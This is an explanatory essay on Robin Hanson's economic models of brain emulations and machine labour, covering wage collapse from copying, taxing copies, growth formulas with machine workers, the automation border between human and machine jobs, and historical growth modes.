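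A family of copies can restrict its numbers only if its members keep to the agreement. Carl Shulman suggested testing copies thoroughly for loyalty and having them consent to deletion after a limited time, before their values could drift. Such a group could probably hold a price better than any human cartel. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson objected that if one central mind allows only short-lived copies of itself, the group loses much of its ability to innovate, because no copy lasts long enough to adapt fully to a particular task. Less tightly controlled rivals could do many jobs better.

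### Refusals and unprofitable entry

Minds willing to be copied may be easy to find. One participant in *Superintelligence 18* expected egoists to consent readily, since they would not identify with the copy that had to do the work. But the copy would also be an egoist, and it might refuse to repay the debt that the original had arranged to buy its brain. Hanson proposed that lenders refuse credit to any upload whose family includes a deliberate defaulter, or lend to the family as a whole. This gives the originals a reason to choose reliable copies, if the law allows such contracts and the family expects to borrow again.

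Even with willing workers, new competitors may stay away. Suppose one family supplies all the specialists in a small field at a wage well above running cost. A second family could train a rival, but it would never recover its training costs if competition then pushed the wage down to running cost. Expecting this, it stays out, and the first family keeps charging more. This is why Hanson's formula includes a payment for getting two workers to compete. The payment would be small per worker in a trade with millions of jobs, but could be most of the wage in a narrow specialism. Copying would therefore push pay close to running cost in common occupations, but perhaps never in rare ones.

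### Taxing copies instead of banning them

Hanson expected strong political pressure to ban uploads, but thought taxing them would be better. The earlier example, continued here with the same illustrative numbers, shows his reasoning. The figures are annual amounts per human worker.

| | Ban on copies | Tax of $10,000 per copy | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | 0 | 3.3 | 9.9 |
| Wage | $60,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
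| Income from other inputs | $180,000 | $260,000 | $327,000 |
| Tax revenue | $0 | $33,000 | $0 |
| Total income of people | $240,000 | $313,000 | $337,000 |

The last row leaves out the copies, whose wages all go to running costs and tax. Without any limit on copying, each human worker loses $50,000 in wages, but the owners of land, factories and other inputs gain $147,000, more than enough to compensate the workers. With the tax, the total is smaller, but the revenue alone replaces most of the $40,000 in lost wages. This matches Hanson's claim, made in prose, that a tax would leave people with less total wealth than free copying but more than a ban. Whether a particular person gains depends on what they own or receive from others.

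The tax would also prevent two-thirds of the copies from existing. Hanson counted this as a loss because he believed it is good to create a life worth living, whereas Hughes held that only existing people have rights. The copies that did exist would pay half their wages to people who were much better off, and Hanson acknowledged in a footnote that, counted per copy, this taxed the poor to benefit the relatively rich. When Hughes called for redistribution from rich to poor, Hanson asked which poor he meant, since a single copy might have almost nothing while its family as a whole was one of the richest in the world.

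Another reason Hanson opposed delay was that computers would go on getting cheaper during a ban. When some country eventually allowed copying, the first uploads could then multiply and run faster than if they had arrived earlier. Wages would fall more suddenly, and the first families would have a greater advantage over later ones. Hughes preferred a slower transition because he thought a rapid one would be dangerous and undemocratic. Delay would also give people time to acquire shares and other assets before their wages fell, though Hanson warned that some might fail to diversify even when they could, and later demand that politicians fix the mistake.

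## A growth model with machine labour that can replace human labour

The copying argument gives the level towards which wages would fall, but not when the fall would begin or how fast the economy would grow in the meantime. Hanson's 1998 growth model, which he said "confirms and illuminates simple intuitions", addresses both questions. It adds machine workers to the Solow-Swan model, the standard growth model in economics courses, and changes as little else as possible.

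### The inputs

Output in the model is

Y = A · L^α · K^β · M^γ

Labour is again L = H + U, where H is the work of people and U is machine labour. M is ordinary computers, K is all other capital, and A is the general level of technology. The exponents α, β and γ are the product shares of labour, other capital and computers.

K includes human capital (education and training) as well as ovens and factories, so α measures the contribution of raw labour only. Part of a skilled worker's wage is a return on training, which is why α can be well below the two-thirds of income that goes to wages in rich countries.

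People either consume output or turn it into new capital:

Y = C + K′ + P · (M′ + U′)

C is consumption, and a prime marks the amount added per year. A unit of ordinary capital always costs one unit of output. A unit of computing capital costs P, the computer price, and can serve either as an ordinary computer or as a machine worker. Hanson separates computers from other capital mainly because P has been falling for a long time. Software belongs in K if its price does not fall as hardware prices do.

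Hanson takes the paths of technology, population and computer prices as given, so faster growth does not speed up invention. He also assumes that capital never wears out and that factories can make more of it instantly.

Hanson cautiously assumes that the product shares total less than one. In his numerical example they add up to 0.77, so doubling every input in the model raises output by only 71%. A second bakery identical to the first would double the output of bread, but it would also need a second site. In an early version of *Economic growth under transformative AI*, the economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek restate Hanson's model with land as an explicit input that nobody can increase. On that reading, land and anything else that factories cannot make account for the remaining 0.23. They also point out that without land, growth would keep accelerating after machines replace people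 instead of settling at a steady rate, because factories could make both workers and equipment with no fixed input to limit them.

### What a computer has to earn

The interest rate I is the return that investors demand for putting off consumption. Hanson assumes that it stays constant as long as output grows at a constant rate. This is true, for example, if all investors are equally impatient and value each doubling of their consumption equally. Ordinary capital keeps its price, so its marginal product only has to equal the interest rate, Y_K = I.

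A computer also has to make up for losing value. Suppose an investor buys one at price P, rents it out for a short time Δt, and sells it again. The rent comes to Y_M · Δt, where Y_M is the marginal product of computers per year. Meanwhile the price changes by P′ · Δt, which is negative. Lending out the same money would have earned I · P · Δt. Investors move their money towards whichever pays more, until the two are equal:

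Y_M · Δt + P′ · Δt = I · P · Δt

Dividing by Δt, and writing ln′P for P′/P, the proportional growth rate of the price, gives

Y_M = (I − ln′P) · P

A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of 34.7% a year, so ln′P is −0.347. (Over a whole year the fall is 29%, because the rate applies to a shrinking amount.) If interest is 5%, a $1,000 computer has to earn money at a rate of $397 a year, of which $50 pays the interest and $347 makes up for the falling price. If computer prices were steady, $50 would be enough. Falling prices therefore give investors a reason to delay buying computers.

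### The switch

At first machine workers cost too much and nobody builds them, so U is zero and people do all the work. The wage is the marginal product of labour:

Y_L = α · Y/H

The wage is a fixed fraction of output per person, so it rises whenever output grows faster than the population. Cheaper computers raise wages because they add to M and so to output.

As computer prices fall, so does the yearly income needed to justify buying a computer, while wages rise. Machine labour becomes worth building once that required income falls to the wage. At 5% interest, with prices halving every two years, a machine that could replace someone earning $60,000 a year isn't worth building until its price drops to about $151,000. If prices were steady, an investor would pay up to $1.2 million for the same machine.

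Once some machine workers exist, investors divide their computing capital between ordinary computers and machine labour until both earn the same return. The wage then equals what a computer has to earn:

Y_L = Y_M = (I − ln′P) · P

Output per person no longer appears in the wage equation. If the interest rate is constant, the wage falls exactly as fast as the computer price. Human incomes can still rise while wages collapse if people keep their share of the capital.

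The equation puts the copying argument into a growth model, but it counts only the cost of capital. A real machine also uses electricity. If electricity did not get cheaper as fast as hardware, it would make up a larger share of a machine worker's cost, and the wage would stop falling once it neared the cost of that worker's electricity.

In this simplest version the switch is abrupt, because machines become competitive in every human job at the same moment. Hanson's later versions spread the switch over many kinds of job.

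### The growth formula

Write g for the growth rate of output, a for that of technology and n for that of the human population, and let p be the rate at which the computer price falls (p = −ln′P). In a Cobb-Douglas economy, output grows at the rate of technology plus the growth of each input times its share:

g = a + α · (growth of L) + β · (growth of K) + γ · (growth of M)

The returns that investors demand determine how fast each kind of capital grows. Ordinary capital has a marginal product of βY/K, which has to stay equal to the constant interest rate, so K grows at the same rate as output. Computers have a marginal product of γY/M, which has to fall as fast as the price. M therefore grows faster than output, at g + p. Before the switch, labour simply grows with the population, at n. Substituting these and solving for g gives

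g = (a + α·n + γ·p) / (1 − β − γ)

After the switch, the marginal product of labour, αY/L, also has to fall as fast as the computer price. Labour therefore grows at g + p, just like computers, and

g = (a + (α + γ)·p) / (1 − α − β − γ)

After the switch, the share α multiplies the rate at which computer prices fall instead of the growth rate of the human population, which no longer appears in the formula. The denominator is also smaller by α. It reflects a feedback in which extra output pays for more capital, which produces more output. Before the switch, the supply of workers is outside this loop because nobody can turn output into more people at will.

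### Hanson's numbers

Hanson chose values that he considered conservative: α = 0.25, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.02, population growth of 1.5% a year, technological progress of 1% a year, and a computer price that halves every two years. Without machine labour, the growth rate is

(0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.0207 / 0.48 = 4.3%

With machine labour it is

(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.77) = 0.1036 / 0.23 = 45%

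The economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 18 months. The first two rows of this table are Hanson's, and the others follow from his equations.

| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of output | 4.3% a year | 45% a year |
| Doubling time | 16 years | 18 months |
| Growth of total labour | 1.5% a year | 80% a year |
| Growth of ordinary computers | 39% a year | 80% a year |
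| Wage | rises 2.8% a year | halves every two years |

Soon after the switch, machines supply almost all labour, so the long-run growth rate of machine labour is also 80%. These rates compound continuously, so an economy growing at 45% is 57% larger after a year. After ten years at these rates, output would be about 90 times as large and the amount of labour about 2,900 times as large. Output per worker, human or machine, and the wage would both have fallen to one thirty-second of their starting levels.

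*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts growth after the switch at 40% a year, roughly the rate at which computing improves when prices halve every two years. Hanson's own figure is 45%.

The formula compares two steady states and leaves out the transition between them, when the interest rate would change. If investors have the preferences described earlier, with an impatience of 2% a year, the interest rate is two points above the growth rate and would jump from about 6% to 47%. The yearly return that a computer has to earn would then double from 41% of its price to 82%. This would offset about two years of falling hardware prices and so delay the fall in wages. These investors would also reinvest 74% of output, up from 36%. If they saved less, the long-run growth rate would be the same, but there would be less capital and fewer machine workers at every date.

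### The reasons for faster growth

Growth rises a little more than tenfold, for two reasons. The numerator rises fivefold, from 2.07% to 10.36%, because the rapid fall in computer prices now applies to 27% of the economy instead of 2%. The feedback from reinvestment, which is one divided by the denominator, doubles from 2.1 to 4.3.

Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum, Hanson explained both causes in words and added a third. Factories can make capable machines in less time than it takes to raise and educate people, and this alone could "easily double or quadruple growth rates". When computers make up most of the workforce, the cost of new workers falls as fast as the cost of computing. A faster-growing economy would also use more computers and invest more in developing them, so computers would improve faster.

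The 45% figure leaves out the third reason, because the model's computer price follows a fixed path however many machines people buy. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, notes that including this reason would speed up the transition. He classes the model with scenarios in which one steady trend overtakes another, without any need for progress to accelerate. Hanson likewise stressed in 2008 that machines able to do most important mental work as well as people would be enough for his forecast, even if they did not become ever more intelligent.

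### If computers stop getting cheaper

The price trend is the most important assumption in this example. Only the first row of the next table comes from Hanson's paper. The other rows use his formula with slower price declines and keep everything else the same.

| Computer price | Growth without machine labour | Growth with machine labour | Wage set by machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 2 years | 4.3% | 45% | halves every 2 years |
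| Halves every 4 years | 3.6% | 25% | halves every 4 years |
| Halves every 10 years | 3.2% | 12% | halves every 10 years |
| Constant | 2.9% | 4.3% | constant |

With constant prices, machine labour raises the economy's growth rate by half. This is a large gain, but it is far short of a tenfold increase and less than the doubling or quadrupling that Hanson later expected from quick production of workers alone. (The two 4.3% figures in the table match by coincidence.) The wage stays at I · P, so people's pay would neither rise nor collapse as the economy grew.

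Even if machine prices stayed constant, employers would eventually switch to machine labour. Without it, wages in the last row rise about 1.4% a year, so they eventually reach the cost of any machine that can do the work. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) make the general point that rising wages will one day make such machines profitable, however expensive they are at first. But if a machine worker costs ten times as much per year as a person, the gap takes about 170 years to close with constant prices, compared with about six years on Hanson's price trend.

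Hardware prices have recently fallen at close to the rate Hanson assumed, though unevenly. Epoch AI estimates that computing performance per dollar spent on AI chips grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, the formula gives growth of 51% with machine labour. Until the middle of 2024, however, performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year, which would give growth of 11%. The estimate covers only the chips and uses their theoretical peak performance.

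Complete servers also need memory, and a memory shortage has raised server prices. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%*, Nvidia's biggest customers will pay the increase from early 2027. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reports that some manufacturers have raised prices months after signing contracts. If a price normally halves every two years, a single 45% increase would set its decline back by about 13 months. In Hanson's model, that delays the switch, or temporarily raises the wage if the switch has already happened. It doesn't affect long-run growth unless the rate at which the price falls also changes.

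Neither set of prices measures P exactly. P is the cost of the computing needed to do a given amount of work, so it also falls when better software lets the same chip do more.

### How much the scarce inputs matter

Growth could still jump without computers getting cheaper relative to other goods if land and other scarce inputs mattered less than Hanson assumed. Trammell and Korinek give land a share of 5%, citing research that puts the share of natural resources below that. They give ordinary capital 33% and labour the rest. While people do the work, every 1% of technological progress produces growth of about 1.5%. Once machines can do all of it, the same 1% produces growth of 20%.

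The feedback explains the difference from the last row of the table. With 5% of the economy outside the loop, the feedback multiplies technological progress by 20, but with Hanson's 23%, it does so by only 4.3. If the share outside the loop stands only for natural resources, Hanson's figure looks very cautious. It is easier to defend if the share also includes other things that are hard to increase, such as permits or suitable sites.

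Hanson's own variation moves in the same direction. Hanson raised all three product shares by 20%, which reduces the leftover share from 23% to about 8%, and lowered technological progress to keep growth before the switch unchanged. The doubling time after the switch fell to less than six months. But nearly all of this faster growth comes from falling computer prices. Technological progress must be as low as about 0.35% a year to match past growth, so with constant computer prices the formula gives growth of only 4.5%. Trammell and Korinek instead get their large jump from a small share for land together with ordinary technological progress.

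In one model from their early version, technology makes equipment cheaper, but the cost of a robot worker never falls. Human wages then stagnate, as they do with constant prices in Hanson's model, but growth can rise sharply. With shares of 30% for equipment, 60% for labour and 10% for land, the growth rate rises sevenfold when robots become worth building. It would rise twenty-one-fold if robots improved as fast as equipment.

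Erdil and Besiroglu go further and leave out both scarce inputs and technological progress. In their model, doubling the number of workers and the stock of capital doubles output. The growth rate depends on the cost of a machine worker, which is constant. They estimate this cost at about $15,000 by dividing the computing done by a human brain, roughly 10^15 operations a second, by the computing a dollar of hardware can do. At that cost, the economy grows more than 30% a year if people save at least 20% of their income. Halving the cost would raise the growth rate by 62%. The estimate assumes software as efficient as a brain, and shortages of energy or land could still limit growth.

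In Hanson's model, by contrast, a one-time drop in the price of computers makes the economy larger, but only a continuing fall makes it grow faster in the long run. Whether rapid growth requires ever-cheaper machines therefore depends on whether doubling all the inputs that can be manufactured nearly doubles output. Hanson acknowledged that growth theorists often assume that it does, or even that output more than doubles, and gave this as one reason to think he had underestimated the effect.

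### Jobs that only people can do

In the simplest model, machines can take every job. In one variation, Hanson assumed that customers would keep paying for some services only if a person provided them, perhaps for reasons of status. If these services have a 5% share, machines take over only 20 of labour's 25 percentage points. Growth after the switch is then 31% a year, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18.

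The effect on wages is much larger. People now earn a fixed 5% of output, divided among a slowly growing population. The wage therefore eventually rises by about 30% a year, doubling every two years and four months, whereas in the original model it halves every two years.

Wages would fall before rising. When machines arrive, most people still work in jobs that machines can do, and their pay falls with the price of computers as they move into the protected services. If growth went straight to its new rate, everyone would have moved after about two years, and the wage would have roughly halved before it began to climb. All of this depends on demand for human service keeping its 5% share while output doubles every couple of years, which Hanson assumes without offering evidence.

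He also checked what would happen if people chose their own hours. They would work a constant fraction of their time while wages kept pace with output, and a smaller constant fraction once wages had become negligible. The growth formula applies in both periods.

### Learning by doing

Hanson's last variation on the simplest model lets experience drive progress. Technology improves with the total amount of output that the economy has ever produced, raised to a power φ (phi). The computer price falls with accumulated experience of computers, raised to a power ψ (psi). Write α̃ for the part of labour's share that people still hold, and γ̃ for the share of computers, including any labour they have taken over. Steady growth is then

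g = α̃·n / (1 − β − φ − γ̃/(1 − ψ))

Hanson set φ to 0.23 and ψ to 0.89, which reproduces 1% technological progress, a computer price that halves every two years, and the 16-year doubling time. He then let machines take over a tiny part of human work by lowering α̃ from 0.25 to 0.241, which reduces the doubling time to 13 months. The same change in the original model reduces it only to 14 years. At 0.24 the formula no longer has a solution, and growth speeds up without limit.

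The result is so sensitive because the denominator starts at only about 0.09. Each percentage point of output that moves from people to computers subtracts 0.09, so a shift of one point reduces the denominator to about zero.

The same sensitivity makes the variation hard to believe. If ordinary computers had no share of output, these values of φ and ψ would give growth of 1.4% a year, so growth should have tripled as computers rose to their 2% share. But Hanson observed in IEEE Spectrum that world growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003 and that no particular technology had much visible effect on it. Learning may well make computers cheaper, but it probably affects the whole economy less than these values imply. Hanson used fixed trends for his main results, partly to avoid the suspicion that such dramatic conclusions came from some peculiarity of the model.

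## Why wages can rise for a long time before they fall

Wages have risen since the Industrial Revolution even as machines have taken over one job after another. NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI* says living standards in advanced economies have risen about twentyfold. It attributes the rise in wages to the scarcity of labour, which became the bottleneck as capital and technology kept growing. Average real wages in the United States rose sixfold in the twentieth century alone, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *how to relax and start loving the robots*. Anyone who forecasts falling wages has to explain why further automation would lower them.

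Hanson's simplest model has an abrupt switch, so it does not explain well why wages can rise for a long time before they fall. In his second model, machines take over jobs gradually.

### A border between people and machines

The second model replaces the single quantity of labour with a continuous range of jobs. Each job has a position θ (theta) between 0 and 1, and output is

ln Y = ln A + β · ln K + ρ · ∫₀¹ ln f(θ) dθ

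f(θ) = a(θ) · h(θ) + m(θ)

Here h(θ) is the number of people in job θ and m(θ) is the number of machines. The human advantage a(θ) is the number of machines needed to replace one person in that job. Hanson orders the jobs so that this advantage rises with θ. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the jobs together, so this is still a Cobb-Douglas function. Every job complements all the others. Each earns the same small share of output, and together they earn the share ρ (rho).

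M now includes every computer, and whether a computer counts as an ordinary tool or a machine worker depends only on the job it does. In the model, machine intelligence therefore arrives as computers become worth using in more jobs, rather than being invented on a particular date.

Employers give each job to people or machines, whichever can do it more cheaply. Since wages and the return on machines are each the same across all jobs, there is one automation border b, the job at which people and machines cost the same for the same work. Machines do all the jobs below b, and people do all the jobs above it.

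People do a fraction 1 − b of the jobs, so they collect that fraction of the income from jobs. Dividing by the number of people gives the wage, Y_H. The same reasoning gives the yearly earnings of a machine, Y_M:

Y_H = ρ · (1 − b) · Y/H

Y_M = ρ · b · Y/M

At the border one person does the work of a(b) machines, so the wage must equal the earnings of a(b) machines, or Y_H = a(b) · Y_M. Substituting the two expressions and rearranging gives the number of machines per person:

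M/H = a(b) · b/(1 − b)

For example, if machines do half the jobs and a person at the border between human and machine jobs is worth two machines, the economy has two machines per person.

### When wages rise and when they fall

Two expressions for wage growth follow, one from the formula for the wage and the other from the condition at the border:

growth of wage = growth of Y − growth of H + growth of (1 − b)

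growth of wage = growth of Y_M + growth of a(b)

In Hanson's account, wages rise as long as output per person grows by a larger factor than people's share of the jobs shrinks. If output per person rises twelvefold while machines take half the jobs, wages still rise sixfold. Hanson argues that wages have risen in the past because machines made all the remaining human work more valuable and have not yet taken enough jobs to cancel the gain.

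Losing the same number of jobs to machines slows wage growth more when people hold fewer jobs to begin with. Suppose output per person grows 2.8% a year, as in the simplest model before machines replace people, and machines take half a percentage point of all jobs each year. If people still hold 95% of the jobs, their share shrinks by about 0.5% a year and wages rise by 2.3%. If they hold only 10%, their share shrinks by 5% a year and wages fall by about 2%.

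In the second expression, with constant interest, a machine's earnings fall as fast as the computer price, which halves every two years in Hanson's example. Wages can rise only while the human advantage at the border grows faster than the price falls. If that advantage has an upper limit, wages eventually fall. Even if a person were worth a thousand machines in the last job, that would offset only about twenty years of falling prices, after which wages would also halve every two years. In Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025), wages similarly converge to the cost of the computing needed to reproduce a person's work.

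As an exception, Hanson allows that wages can rise for ever if the advantage grows without limit in the last few jobs, and grows quickly enough. By his equations, at the 45% growth rate from the simplest model, the advantage must rise by about 74% each time people's share of the jobs halves. If it doubles each time, wages rise by about 4% a year, although output per person grows ten times as fast. If it rises only by half, wages fall by about 6% a year. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, find the same division in a later model, where wages collapse if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, but may rise for ever if enough very complex tasks always remain.

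### From a quarter of the jobs to three-quarters in four years

To show how fast the border could move, Hanson supposes that the human advantage is three times as large in the job at θ = 0.75 as in the job at θ = 0.25. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, machines could go from doing 25% of the jobs to 75% in four years.

The formula for M/H confirms this. The factor b/(1 − b) rises from one-third to three, which is ninefold, and a(b) rises threefold. Machines per person must therefore increase 27-fold. Since M/H also equals ρ · b · (Y/H) / Y_M, the increase has three sources:

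- the computer price, and with it what a machine must earn, falls to a quarter, which supplies a factor of 4;
- output per person grows by a factor of about 2.25;
- machines do three times as many jobs, which supplies a factor of 3.

Multiplied together, these make 27.

Hanson does not mention what happens to the wage in this example, but it falls to three-quarters of its starting level, because a machine earns a quarter of what it did and a person at the border is worth three times as many machines as before. Output per person more than doubles over the same period. Wages can therefore start to fall while people still do most of the jobs, if the border moves fast enough.

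The assumed growth of 22% is high, but it is consistent with Hanson's other numbers. With the product shares and trends of the simplest model, and an advantage that rises smoothly from job to job, output growth increases from 17% to 38% a year as machines' share of jobs rises from a quarter to three-quarters, which takes about 3.7 years. These figures omit a term for the rising advantage that appears in Hanson's published growth equation but does not follow from the production function. The wage results do not need this term. If output per person grew only 2.8% a year, the transition would take nearly six years and the wage would fall by 61%. A rising interest rate would slow the transition, as in the simplest model.

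The threefold difference in advantage is an illustration, not an estimate. The next table varies it and keeps everything else in the example the same.

| Human advantage at θ = 0.75 relative to θ = 0.25 | Rise in machines per person | Time taken | Wage at the end, relative to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 9-fold | 2 years | 0.5 |
| 3 times | 27-fold | 4 years | 0.75 |
| 10 times | 90-fold | 6.2 years | 1.2 |
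| 100 times | 900-fold | 10.4 years | 2.7 |

Wages can rise for a long time when jobs differ greatly, because machines must become much cheaper before they can take the next job, and the growing economy raises wages in the meantime. Machines spread quickly and wages fall if jobs are alike.

All of this treats workers as interchangeable. The economist Russ Roberts raised a related point in a podcast with Hanson, arguing that machines would raise the pay of workers whose labour complements theirs. Hanson answered in *Roberts On Robots*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that letting in trillions of immigrants willing to work for a dollar an hour would lower wages to a dollar, and that cheap robots would have the same effect on wages for the tasks they do. He thought wages would probably fall overall.

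Roberts is right that the jobs above the border become more valuable in the model, but displaced workers move into them and bring the pay down. If people could not change jobs, and output per person still grew as in the four-year example, pay in the safest quarter of jobs would more than double. Workers in the first job machines take over would have to work for a quarter of their old wage.

### Separating hardware, software and training

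In Hanson's third model, an employer can fill a job with either a person's raw labour plus education and training, or computer hardware plus software. Only hardware gets rapidly cheaper. Training and software cost the same as ordinary capital, so both have to earn the interest rate. Hanson also assumes that people keep some advantage in every job, because they are "smarter" and training them achieves more than spending the same amount on software.

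There is again a single border. If raw labour, or the hardware that replaces it, has an exponent λ (lambda) in the border job, the two options cost the same when

Y_H = a(b)^(1/λ) · Y_M

In a job where raw labour and training matter equally, λ is one-half, and a threefold human advantage means raw labour earns nine times as much as hardware. All of the advantage goes to raw labour because investors in training receive only the interest rate.

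The earlier results about wages and the number of machines still hold if b is replaced by hardware's share of the combined earnings of hardware and raw labour. As long as the human advantage has a limit, the pay for raw labour therefore eventually falls with the price of hardware, even if software never gets cheaper. Hanson models better software as a human advantage that shrinks over time in each job, which means machines can take over more jobs even when hardware prices do not change.

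### The rising sea

In IEEE Spectrum in 2008, Hanson illustrated the same idea by comparing jobs to land and machines to the sea. The land is higher where humans have a greater advantage, so work such as gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing is on high ground. At the shore, people and machines are equally cost-effective, and the water rises when machines become cheaper or smarter.

In the model, the height of the water is Y_H/Y_M, the number of machines an employer can get for the price of one worker. Higher wages therefore raise the water, as cheaper machines do, and falling wages slow its rise.

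Moravec had used a similar image in a 1998 paper. The lowlands were arithmetic and rote memorisation, the foothills were chess and theorem proving, and the peaks were locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction. He expected the water to cover the peaks within about half a century. His landscape shows only what computers can do, but Hanson's can help explain wages because it also takes account of cost.

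While each improvement in machines takes over only a few jobs, people grow richer as machines improve. If a vast number of jobs become worth automating at about the same point, the next small improvement can take them all over. Hanson expected this to happen if emulations turned out to be the cheapest smart machines. An emulation would be about as able as a person in most jobs, so it would be worth using in hardly any of them while it costs more than a person, and in nearly all of them once it costs less. This is close to the first row of the table, where the transition takes two years and the wage halves.

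Emulations would not become able to do all human jobs at exactly the same time. Early uploads might have only crude hands, so manual work could take longer to automate. Engineered AI might also have taken many jobs before emulations arrived, and systems with abilities as uneven as those of present AI would take over different jobs at more widely spread times.

After Hanson presented the picture at a conference in 2010, a blogger at Asymptosis asked in *Are Machines Replacing Humans?* whether the water had already reached the plateau, perhaps in the 1970s. Hanson replied in the comments that it had not, because machine owners received less than 10% of world income. He expected the transition to take less than ten years once it came. A commenter doubted that anyone could install the machines so quickly. That objection also applies to the four-year example, since Hanson's models assume instant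 production.

### New kinds of job

These models assume a fixed range of jobs, and Hanson concedes that his paper does not consider new kinds of job. This is a serious omission for a theory meant to fit the past. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, compared eight decades of American job titles with census data and found that most people now work in specialties that did not exist in 1940. They criticise research that treats the set of human tasks as finite, because that assumption implies that automation confines people to an ever narrower range of work.

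New jobs would raise wages in Hanson's model if people did them. If they appeared fast enough to keep people's share of all jobs constant, wages would grow as fast as output per person. In the four-year example, machines end up with three-quarters of the original jobs, so for people to keep three-quarters of the total, the number of kinds of job would have to at least triple in four years. Two-thirds of all jobs would then be new. In the United States, new specialties took about eighty years to account for most employment.

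New jobs also help only if machines cannot do them as cheaply as people can. Trammell and Korinek think people will keep inventing tasks, many of them more complex than the old ones, so counting how many existing tasks machines can do may make full automation look closer than it is. But they argue that people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, and that machines with all of these could do any new human job too. Korinek and Suh make a similar point about prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI systems. It is a new occupation made up of old activities, such as deciding what one wants, writing it down and judging the result.

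Being relatively better at some of the new jobs would not guarantee people good pay, which is also a limit of Simon's argument from comparative advantage. In Harvard Magazine's *Harvard economist Richard Freeman on the risks of robotization of the economy* (2016), Freeman imagines a robot that is twice as efficient as a person at driving and 50% more efficient at picking blueberries. The robot should drive and the person should pick. But if the robot costs $10 an hour, no farmer will pay the picker more than $6.67 an hour. The same limit would apply to a new job in which the robot is also 50% more efficient.

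The objection is therefore strongest against a forecast of when wages will fall. New jobs could delay the fall for a long time while machines have only some human abilities, and Hanson's model leaves this out. They could prevent the fall only if people's advantage in the new jobs kept growing without limit, or if customers insisted on a human worker. Even a large advantage may not last. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) points out that the work left to people generates data that later helps AI do it. The objection has little force for emulations at any stage, because an emulation could learn a new job about as well as the person it copies.

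## Past jumps in economic growth as evidence for another

Hanson defended his growth model, in which the economy doubles every 18 months, by arguing that world growth had sped up before, and by much more than the tenfold increase in the model. He expected many people to take the doubling time as proof of a mistake because it is so far outside experience. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised several times up to October 2000) presents his evidence. It divides the past into growth modes, long periods in which world output grew at a roughly constant exponential rate, and uses the jumps between them to estimate when another jump might come and how large it might be.

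### Two million years of world output

Economic historians have estimates of world output for only the last century or two. To go further back, the economist Brad De Long started from estimates of population. If most people lived near subsistence, as Malthus thought, then their numbers roughly indicate how much they produced. De Long adjusted for differences in income by assuming a simple relation between population growth and income per person.

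Hanson took most of his 54 data points from De Long and measured output by the number of people it could have supported at subsistence. For dates before 10,000 BC, he replaced De Long's figures with two newer ones, about 10,000 people two million years ago and about half a million around 750,000 BC. His estimate of growth in the hunting era therefore depends on these two points and the roughly four million people alive at its end. Growth from 10,000 to four million is between eight and nine doublings, or one about every 230,000 years. The middle point lies close to that path, but the genetic research behind the earliest figure showed only that steady exponential growth could not be ruled out.

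### Two ways to fit the data

Hanson first modelled world output as a sum of four exponential terms:

Y(t) = c₁·e^(g₁t) + c₂·e^(g₂t) + c₃·e^(g₃t) + c₄·e^(g₄t)

Each term has its own starting level c and constant growth rate g. A fast-growing term can be negligible for a very long time before it overtakes the others. Hanson thought this matched the early history of farming, since farming populations seem to have grown exponentially for several thousand years before they were large enough to affect the world total.

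The sum fits the data with an average error of 1.8%. But one of its terms, which doubles every 58 years and dominates from 1730 to 1903, has no obvious meaning. Hanson suspected that this term appears only because a plain sum cannot reproduce a slow transition from farming to industry.

He therefore tried a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function, which economists normally use to combine inputs that can partly replace each other. It joins two terms x and y like this:

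C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

When a is 1, this is an ordinary sum. A higher a makes the switch between terms more sudden, and an a close to zero makes it very slow. With three terms, and a separate a for each transition, the average error is 1.7%. The best value of a is 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. Hanson explains the difference by arguing that farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labour, whereas farming and industry complemented each other. Better farming freed workers for factories, and industrial technology improved farms.

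| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four | Largest term from | Doubling time, CES | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson preferred the CES version. Oddly, industry does not overtake farming in this version until 2020, so much of the modern economy outside agriculture has to count as part of the farming mode. Its 6.3-year doubling time for industry is also much shorter than the roughly 15 years the world economy took to double when he wrote. He explained the difference by saying that the world was still in a long, slow transition.

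For comparison, Hanson fitted a hyperbola, a curve on which growth keeps accelerating until output becomes infinite at a definite date. The best one reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10%. This is weaker evidence for the exponentials than it seems, because each of Hanson's models has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has about three. An error of 1.7% also measures only how closely the curve fits De Long's estimates, which may themselves be off by much more.

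Hanson also refitted both models using only the data up to 1900 and compared their predictions with the twentieth century, when world output grew 37-fold. The sum of four exponentials gave 35-fold, and the CES version gave only 22-fold, mainly because it put the arrival of industry at 2060 instead of 2020. The CES estimate of the industrial doubling time hardly changed, at 6.4 years. Hanson concluded that his estimates of growth rates were more reliable than his estimates of dates. This test covers growth within a mode that had already begun by 1900, so it does not show whether the method can predict a new one.

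### From past jumps to the next one

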